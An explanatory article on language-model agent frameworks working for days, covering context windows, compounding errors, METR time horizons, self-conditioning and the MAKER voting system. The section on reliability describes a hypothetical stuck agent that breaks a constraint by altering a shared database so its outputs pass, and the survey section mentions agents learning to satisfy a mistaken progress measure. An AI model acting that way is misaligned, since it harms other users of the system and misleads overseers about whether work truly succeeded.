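# Language-model agents organised by roles and rules: can they work reliably for days, and how far does the context window limit them?

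## What is a bureaucracy of language-model agents?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Each call to a model is short, and the model stores nothing from it afterwards. A bureaucracy of language-model agents combines many such calls to do one long piece of work. A program gives the calls written rules and separate roles, such as planning, doing and reviewing, and passes the output of one call to the next, as an office passes a file from desk to desk. The name follows a 2021 forecast. Developers now more often use the terms "agent frameworks", "multi-agent systems" or "harnesses" for roughly the same thing.

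People disagree about whether such an organisation can work for days without a person stepping in. The disagreement depends on a few concepts, which one example can introduce.

### The parts, in one example

Suppose a company wants to translate its billing program, 80,000 lines of Python, into Go, a faster programming language. It gives the job to an agent on Monday morning and expects the result by Wednesday evening. The new program must produce the same invoices, to the cent, and must keep the same database format because other programs use the database.

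Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens, so the old program is about 800,000. The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account in one call. It has to hold everything the model uses: the instructions, the code, the results of earlier actions and the model's own earlier output. If the window holds a million tokens, the old program fills four fifths of it, and the new program will overflow the rest before it is half written. ploeh blog's *AI-friendly code?* (2026) relays complaints from developers that models have more trouble extending a system without breaking something as the system grows, along with speculation that the window is the cause. The blog makes clear that this is hearsay, and the window may be only one cause.

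A language model by itself can only produce text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that a surrounding program runs on request, such as opening a file, searching the code or running the tests. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads the task and the list of tools and chooses an action, such as opening the file that computes sales tax. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and chooses again, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the job is done or the program reaches a limit. A three-day port may take thousands of rounds, each of which adds more text.

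The program and the prompts around the model are called the scaffold, or harness. The scaffold builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores the state of the work and schedules the checks. When the context window is nearly full, it also has to drop or shorten part of the input, usually by replacing the history with a summary (compaction).

One agent in one loop could attempt the port alone. In a bureaucracy, the first call on Monday goes to a planner, which reads the list of files and the documentation and divides the port into 120 modules, ordered so that each can build on finished ones. An orchestrator then assigns each module to a subagent, an agent that does one part of the work in its own fresh context window. The subagent for the tax module gets the old tax code, a description of the functions that code calls, and the conventions for the new version, perhaps 30,000 tokens in all,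 and nothing about most of the other modules. It returns a file of Go code and a short report. The orchestrator reads only the report, so its window fills much more slowly than if it had translated the code itself.

A reviewer, which can be the same model with a different prompt, then looks for faults in the file. Anything that judges a result is a verifier, whether it is a test, a program, another model or a person. The best verifier for this job is an ordinary program that feeds 10,000 old orders to both versions of the code and compares the invoices. The reviewer is a weaker verifier because it may misunderstand the old code in the same way as the worker did.

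The office depends on two kinds of text. The rule file goes into every call and contains the standing instructions, including the one about the database, which the worker on module 87 would otherwise have no way of knowing. The progress notes are a form of external memory, meaning files or databases outside the window that an agent can write to and read again. They record which modules are finished and what the agents have decided, for example that the new program stores money as whole cents. If the orchestrator's window fills up on Tuesday night, a new orchestrator can start from the plan, the notes and the code.

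### Where the idea came from

The idea of splitting a long piece of thinking among many short-lived workers is older than useful language models. Around 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a limited time to answer it, say fifteen minutes, and may pass sub-questions to other people, who may do the same under the same time limit. If everyone asks five sub-questions and the tree goes four levels below the top, 781 people contribute to one answer and none of them works for more than fifteen minutes. Christiano was interested in oversight, because the question of whether an AI system's proposed action is a good one might break down into pieces small enough for a person to answer, or for a model trained to imitate a person. Factored cognition is the wider hypothesis that hard thinking breaks down in this way, and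 the research organisation Ought set out to test it with human participants. Critics called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail as real ones do, because somebody has to divide the problem well before anybody can solve the parts, and that is itself hard. Defenders replied that the person at the top weighs the reports and makes up their own mind, and that identical workers have less office politics. A further difficulty is that real bureaucracies work partly because employees ignore a silly division of labour when they see one, and HCH has no obvious way to allow this.

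In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) used the word "bureaucracy" for arrangements of language models. He wrote the next five years as a story, one year at a time. The first bureaucracies appear in 2022. When a user asks for a USB stick, a large bureaucracy of prompts passes the request to a smaller one, which compares prices and buys it. In 2024 the models write notes to themselves, but they get distracted and drift into gibberish, and nobody can get them to do most tasks acceptably all the time. In 2025 the fashion has moved from bigger models to "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". The assistants finally work for serious economic tasks in 2026, the last year of the story.

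Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Kokotajlo what he had meant by "bureaucracy". He described frameworks in which one agent calls another and a further one reviews the work, and said that this was basically what people now call agent frameworks. He could not remember whether anyone was building such things in 2021. Parts of his forecast were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that an AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, where the forecast had put it in 2025. Kokotajlo also told Collier that he had been wrong about how agents would become good. He had expected companies to train language models on games, but they trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Much of the agents' ability came from training, both in the forecast and in reality, so the forecast's success is no evidence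 that a clever arrangement of calls is enough by itself.

The first popular attempts came in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. AutoGPT, by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, ran the model in a loop. Each time, the model wrote a plan, a criticism of the plan and a next command, which the program then ran. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was organised more like an office. One call to the model carried out the top task on a list, a second wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. A database of past results served as memory. Both programs spread quickly among developers, but users found that the agents tended to repeat steps, get sidetracked and run up bills without finishing, much like the agents imagined for 2024 in the 2021 story. By default, both programs relied on the model's own output to decide whether a task was done, with no independent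 check.

### Is the fault in the scaffold or in the task?

One explanation for such failures is that the models are good enough but the scaffolds are poor. Leventov, an independent researcher, wrote in a forum comment that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, and perhaps earlier models could already work very reliably over long tasks. He thought they lacked only better logic in the scaffold and a budget for more calls.

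Leventov had noticed that the model often missed crucial considerations even when its input was shorter than 50,000 tokens. He therefore proposed that the scaffold split the input into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and use a smaller, cheaper model to check whether the output took proper account of each piece. If a check failed, the scaffold would use a more expensive method: several fresh attempts that it compares with one another, a review by the large model over smaller pieces of the input, or a hierarchical splitting of the whole context. It would make more attempts where the model's uncertainty was high. Leventov compared the agents of the day to the huge, wasteful models of 2021, which models a fraction of their size later overtook. He expected very reliable agents within four years, even if the models themselves did not improve.

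The comment reports no trial of the method, only that the omissions seemed obvious to him. In principle, the method can catch some errors. If the new tax module leaves out an exemption, a checker that sees both the old lines and the new code has enough information to find the omission. But suppose the old discount module passes on fractions of a cent and the old invoice module rounds them at the end, while the new discount module rounds immediately because the notes mention whole cents. Each new module looks reasonable next to its original, but some invoices are a cent out, and no single piece of 1,000 tokens contains the mistake. The comparison of invoices would reveal that something is wrong, but an agent would still have to look at both modules together to find the cause.

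Another optimistic view is that the scaffold is temporary. In *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the head of Google AI Studio predicts that models will absorb the scaffolding within about twelve months and run it natively. He works for a company that sells models, and his prediction leaves open whether the absorbed version would handle the rounding error any better.

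The opposing view is that errors in long work are mostly of the second sort. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that language models lack true agency and struggle to stay on target across long inferential distances, meaning chains of reasoning in which each step rests on conclusions from earlier in the same job. A reader replying to the post explained the difficulty in terms of the context window. Any large project builds up many interdependent details, such as who decided what, which parts rely on which, and the system's peculiar limits. None of these details are on the internet, so the model cannot have learned them in training and has to get them from the window. The reader expected models to do worse the more of these details a job needs, "now and forever".

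The same reply contains a useful test. Bob, a capable stranger, replaces Alice without warning partway through a task, and he can talk to her briefly and read her notes. If Bob can carry on smoothly after very little time, the task suits a chain of model calls, and the reader expected future models to manage tasks like that. If he would need weeks to become useful, the notes do not contain enough. Models take in an unfamiliar system faster than people over seconds and minutes, but people keep getting better at it for months. Most of the 120 modules in the port would probably pass the test, though the rounding of money might not. Even when a task passes, whoever writes the notes has to know what to keep and what to throw away, which may take an understanding of the whole.

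*Why Software Automation Is Hard* names context as the biggest obstacle to automating programmers' work, both the size of the context windows and the way they are filled. A person uses only a little of their vast background knowledge for any one task. They usually can't tell in advance which parts they will need, but the relevant memory comes to mind as they work. An orchestrator that writes a brief for a worker has to choose in advance what background to include.

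*My AI Predictions for 2027* illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person has to solve a deep problem, but every ten seconds they write down one word and then forget everything about the problem except the words written so far, including any half-formed sense of which paths looked promising. This describes one agent handing over to another, where normally only text passes between them, better than it describes a model writing a single answer. It exaggerates what is lost within a single answer, because a model producing its next token can draw on the internal results of its work on all the earlier ones.

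The two sides disagree about how much of a long task people or models can put into writing, and whether the right text will reach the right model call at the right time. Leventov proposes rechecking the work piece by piece and paying for the extra checks. The sceptics think that dividing tightly connected work into pieces causes the problem.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the first side for one class of work. The evidence concerns a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, often 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR maintains a well-known set of tasks for measuring time horizons. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on certain large, easily checked software tasks is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Its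 writer had expected a factor of about four. This is one researcher's estimate and is very uncertain (a factor well above 100 is plausible, according to the post). The port resembles these tasks in one important way, because the old program supplies the right answers. A company that wanted a new billing system designed from scratch would have no old program to check it against.

### What "reliable for days" requires

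All 120 modules of the port must exist in Go, work together and produce the right invoices. The agent's statement that they do is not enough evidence.

The work must also meet its constraints, which are instructions about how to do it or what not to do, rather than what to produce. For example, an agent that gets stuck might break a constraint by adding a column to a database table, which makes every invoice match but stops another department's program from working. Someone who checked only whether the invoices matched would count this run as a success.

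The agents must also work without anyone having to rescue them. If an engineer looks in on Tuesday evening, sees two workers overwriting each other's files and restarts one of them, the result may be excellent, but the agents and the engineer produced it together. Descriptions of long runs do not always make clear whether a person intervened. Choosing the task, writing the rule file and building the comparison program beforehand count as setup rather than rescue, though they can take a good deal of skilled work and belong in any account of the cost.

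A time horizon does not measure all this. It counts the hours a skilled person would need, while the three days in the example are the agents' running time, in which they might do work that would take a person months or only an afternoon. A 50% horizon also means that half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, which is too many to trust the agents with a billing system. A successful run also has to meet every requirement. If a bureaucracy finished the port in 90% of runs, kept to the constraints in 90% and needed no rescue in 90%, and if these were independent of one another, it would meet all three requirements in about 73% of runs. Each of those rates depends on thousands of steps, over which even rare mistakes accumulate.

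## Why do small errors end long tasks?

In the simplest model of a job like the three-day port, every step has to go right. Call the chance that a step succeeds *p*. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that a failure at one step makes failure at the next neither more nor less likely, and that nothing ever puts an error right. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a clean run falls to *s*:

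*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate per step | Steps with a 50% chance of a clean run | Steps with a 90% chance | Steps with a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

If the port takes 3,000 rounds, an agent that gets 99.9% of them right finishes without an error in about 5% of attempts. An agent that gets 99.99% right does so in 74%. Someone who tried both agents on a hundred single steps would probably see no difference.

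*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and concludes that, once a model is good, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. Progress that looks slow on short tests may therefore be fast on long ones. But an agent that gets through 693 steps half the time can manage only about 10 if it must succeed 99% of the time.

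### What repair changes

Small errors end long tasks mainly when nothing corrects them. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but tests catch 90% of the errors and the agent undoes them before they do harm. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the length of task the agent can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, without any improvement in the model itself.

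Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula without repair to argue against language models in general. He presented the argument in March 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University and in posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, each based on everything before it. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, LeCun argued, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Training can make *e* smaller, he wrote, but can't eliminate the problem. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) still called such models "doomed". *Objective-Driven AI*, Demin's notes on one of LeCun's 2023 talks, describes the alternative he wanted as a system that has a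 model of the world and searches for the actions that best achieve an objective.

The argument holds only if a model can never recover from a wrong token. A model that writes a bad line in the tax module may notice it two lines later, or when a test fails, and rewrite it. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might instead drift back towards the truth. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) finds that reply completely reasonable.

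*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) compares LeCun's formula with a two-state model in which an agent that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at each step. If sound work goes wrong with a probability of 1% per step and faulty work is repaired with a probability of 10%, the chance that the work is sound settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the job lasts. Without repair, the chance of 3,000 clean steps at the same error rate is less than one in a trillion. The page gives the type-checker of Lean, a language for formal proofs, as an example of a verifier that makes recovery possible. It rejects an invalid step, and the model can then try another.

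LeCun's formula still applies to undetected errors. If checks miss one error in a hundred, an agent with a 1% error rate makes an undetected error once in 10,000 steps and has a 74% chance of making none over 3,000 steps. In the port, the compiler catches a misspelt function name within seconds, but the rounding mistake goes unnoticed until somebody compares invoices, and by then forty other modules may depend on it.

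### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked in METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, for the pattern that unrepaired errors would produce. He measured a task's length in minutes of skilled human work instead of steps, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Every agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

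Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, though it had one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

Two points on the curve are enough for a rough test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, the 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5, released at the end of that year, was much further off. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio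 of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, that 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Working from the 27-minute horizon instead gives a half-life of 84 minutes, at which the agent should complete about 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, whereas METR estimated 50%.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the curve METR fits. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a logistic (S-shaped) curve with two parameters, the 50% horizon *h* and the slope β. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

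To measure the effect, METR's analyst took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, still below Ord's 0.32.

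The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human completion times lie within a factor of three of a task's true length. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a human completion time, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. A very rough correction for this noise also raises the ratio for Opus 4.6, to about 0.17. There was little data for Opus 4.5 because the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

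Another cause is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that four tasks in ten are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other six are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task, but across the whole set the 80% horizon is 28 minutes and the 50% horizon is about five and a quarter hours. The ratio between them is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. This invented example shows that Ord's mechanism could hold for each task and still fail the test on the whole suite.

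There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all succeed only once in 64 cases. Many of the failures are therefore correlated errors, shared by repeated attempts at the same task, so a fresh attempt at one of these tasks is likely to fail again.

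*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. This makes "80% reliable" ambiguous. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute on tasks picked at random. In reply, a statistician who works with METR reported that a similar model of his own gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Because these estimates differ so much, the ratio of two horizons is weak evidence about how agents fail.

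Hamilton (2026) made a more direct comparison by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts. The chance of surviving to length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the scale and *k* determines whether the failure rate changes. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant, as in Ord's model, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and dropped his assumption of a constant rate. The value of *k* clustered around 0.6 for the models, with little change over the years, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had improved mainly by failing less at every length.

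At *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and at the human value of *k*, about 0.05. The ratio for Opus 4.5 would require a *k* of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected the model's *k* to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any single model.

Hamilton interprets the falling rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. The data can't establish this, because they record only whether an attempt passed or failed, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a falling rate, as Ord had pointed out in 2025, because the tasks an agent works on longest without failing are mostly the ones that suit it.

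The 99% horizon would be the most useful number for the billing company, but it is also the least certain. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

Success rates on tasks of different lengths reveal little about what happens inside a run, so Sinha and colleagues counted errors step by step on a task that requires almost no thought. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model got all the knowledge it needed from the dictionary and the plan from the words, it could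 fail only in carrying out the steps.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, more than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, contained an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn. The researchers also checked whether the model updated its previous total correctly on each turn, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the run went on. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task required no knowledge that a small model lacked.

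The fall had two possible causes. The model might find a longer input harder to use, whatever it contained, a problem called context degradation. Or the model's own mistakes might lead it to make more, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the amount of text the same.

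With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect under this condition, but their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers suggest that because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

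Reasoning models did not show this effect. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them with rewards for correct results. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, because rewards depended on the right answer. It may also have helped that the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they started each turn without it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

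Other remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to check their previous total on every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes while checking. Majority voting among several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, because each step of a running total needs only the last sum. In the port, however, an orchestrator shown only recent turns would lose Monday's decision to store money as whole cents, and any faulty code from Monday would remain in the files for the next agent to read and copy.

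The same study also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the large models failed beyond about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These 2025 models have since had successors, so the ranking is out of date, but the arithmetic is still useful. Under the simple model, 120 steps at 80% implies one fatal error in about 540 steps, and 2,176 implies one in about 9,750. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 therefore differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in success per step, but by a factor of 18 in the number of steps they can complete. If each addition took ten tokens, LeCun's *e* for GPT-5 would be about one in 100,000, unless the model was correcting some errors along the way.

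Adding numbers is much simpler than replacing a billing program. The researchers call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and their score for a whole run gives no credit for correcting a mistake. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, they read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. By their estimate, something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. In WebShop, for example, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers judged these cases by hand, and an agent can repeat itself for other reasons, such as failing to find an alternative.

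The rising error rate here is compatible with the falling one in Hamilton's analysis because the two studies made different comparisons. Sinha and colleagues tracked equally difficult steps within a run and saw the rise in models without reasoning. Hamilton compared whole tasks of different lengths, which also differ in difficulty.

### Where agents' runs break

Agents usually have to make their own plan, and the plan can be wrong before they take the first step. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so a short task still counts as short if an agent fails it by clicking a dead button fifty times. They made tasks longer by adding necessary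 steps or joining several tasks together.

Success held steady or fell gradually over the first extensions, then dropped sharply towards almost complete failure. Under the formula *p*ⁿ, success would instead fall fastest at the start and then level off. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on database and operating-system tasks. A single error rate per step can't describe all of this. Later steps may depend on more of the earlier work, or a longer task may be more likely to contain something the agent can't do at all. The results come from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, neither of which was its maker's largest model in 2025, so the points at which success dropped are probably out of date.

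Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven kinds. Four arise while the agent works, when it misreads its surroundings, misunderstands the instruction, plans badly or builds on an earlier mistake. These made up 72.5% of failures. The researchers attribute the other 27.5% to the agent's design. In these cases, information no longer fits in the context window, the agent overlooks instructions that are still in it, or the agent makes false assumptions. Bad sub-plans were especially damaging because they often came early and later actions relied on them.

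In one of their database examples, an agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses the table, so every total comes out too high. This single mistake is enough to spoil the results, because later steps carry it forward even when they are done correctly. In the simple model an error ends the run, but here the run continues and the result looks finished.

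A language model labelled the failures behind these percentages. On a sample of 40 failed runs, its agreement with one human expert was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other, so the boundaries between the categories are partly a matter of opinion. The researchers recommend better planning, checks during the run and memory that retrieves earlier constraints. They also conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but failures of 2025 models are weak evidence for that. The running-sum experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the reasoning models may have avoided self-conditioning because of their training or because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the context.

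No general theory connects these results yet. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any theory can predict reliability over them. It separates three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A model with a short window can get through a long task if a scaffold summarises the earlier work, though this carries some risk of error. Even a very large window may not preserve any information between sessions.

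They also find that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If the port produces a wrong invoice on Wednesday evening, nobody can tell from the failed comparison which of thousands of steps caused it. Researchers have responded by scoring individual steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. Chen and colleagues warn that the training and evaluation scores may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn to satisfy a mistaken measure and pass a test that contains the same mistake.

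## Can voting over very small steps remove the errors?

A model that gets one step in a thousand wrong will usually get the same step right if a program asks again. A scaffold can therefore request every step several times and keep the most common answer. Majority voting helped only slightly in the running-sum experiment, but there the model's context also held all of its earlier answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with dividing the work into much smaller steps. Their system, MAKER, made more than a million moves in a puzzle without an error.

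### One call for every move

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Models that had to write out all the moves in one answer did well with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

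MAKER makes a separate call for each move. An agent's role is the move it has to make, not a human-like role such as planner or reviewer. The prompt contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that determines every move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next prompt. Nothing else carries over, so the prompt is as short at move 900,000 as at the start, and it contains no earlier mistakes that could lead to self-conditioning.

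For each move, the program collects answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. With *k* = 3, the program accepts a move if the first three answers match, and asks for more if any of them differ.

The program discards an answer before the vote and asks again if the answer is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. The researchers had noticed that a confused model tends to repeat the same reasoning. In one case, the model decided that three moves were legal where the strategy allows only one, and it kept rechecking the position until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The program also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The researchers count this as a format check,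 but it also catches some wrong answers because it uses a fact about the puzzle.

The researchers ran MAKER with 20 disks, *k* = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. They had chosen gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, based on price. It is not a reasoning model, although it wrote out some working before giving a move. In their tests of single moves, several small models made errors about as rarely as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rates hardly changed as the researchers added disks.

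### Why a lead of three can be enough

Let *p* be the chance that one call gives the right answer, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. Each vote then raises the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* or lowers it by one with probability 1 − *p*. Voting stops when either answer is *k* votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones. If every right vote became a wrong one and every wrong vote a right one, the wrong answer would win instead. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as this mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the total chance that the right answer wins is also (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the total chance that it loses. The right answer therefore wins the step with probability

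1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

and, if *p* is the same at every step, it wins all *s* steps with probability

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The formula gives these chances of a perfect run with 20 disks:

| Success rate of one call | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | about 0 | 34% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 98% |

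Without voting, a model with a success rate of 99.9% would make about a thousand mistakes over the same number of moves.

The number of model calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, *s*. When failure is unlikely, the chance that the run fails is about *s* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.99, raising *k* by one divides that chance by 99, so an agent could take on a task 99 times as long at the same risk. The necessary *k* therefore grows with the logarithm of *s*. Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, so the total number of calls grows as *s* ln *s*. The 20-disk puzzle needs about 3.15 million calls at *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, and 4.28 million at *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4. The second model makes ten times as many mistakes but needs only about a third more calls. The calls for one step can run in parallel, but each step has to wait for the position that the previous one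 produced. At two seconds per step, the puzzle would take 24 days.

Voting costs more if each call makes several moves. Suppose a call makes *m* moves and its vote counts for an answer only if all of them match. The whole answer is right with probability *p*ᵐ, so as *m* grows, the program has to draw more answers before enough of them agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises by a factor of 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹ for the same *k*. At *p* = 0.99, ten moves per call add only 9% to the cost, but a hundred multiply it by 2.7 and a thousand by about 23,000. Short batches are therefore affordable, as long as the model is as accurate on each move of a batch as on a single move.

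The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same problem in hardware. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he showed that a machine can compute reliably with parts that sometimes fail, provided the failures are rare enough and independent. His design sends each signal along a bundle of lines and restores it on the way by majority vote. The voting parts in his machine could fail too, whereas an ordinary program counts MAKER's votes and practically never miscounts.

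*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the later theory of error-correcting codes to agents that check overlapping parts of a task. It treats each part as a claim that is either right or wrong, and calculates the share of claims still unresolved after several rounds of checking. Some groups of claims stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run, unless somebody adds checks that connect them to claims outside the group. The theory covers missing answers, for example when a test times out, but assumes that every answer that arrives is right, so it does not cover agents that are confidently wrong or wrong together.

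### When the most popular answer is wrong

Voting makes the more likely answer win more often, whether or not it is right. If one call is right 60% of the time, requiring a lead of ten votes raises that to 98%. If it is right 40% of the time, a lead of three (*k* = 3) lowers that to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%. Even if every other move among the million were certain to be right, one such step would limit the run's chance of success to 23% with *k* = 3. The average error rate would not reveal the problem, because one bad step in a million barely changes it.

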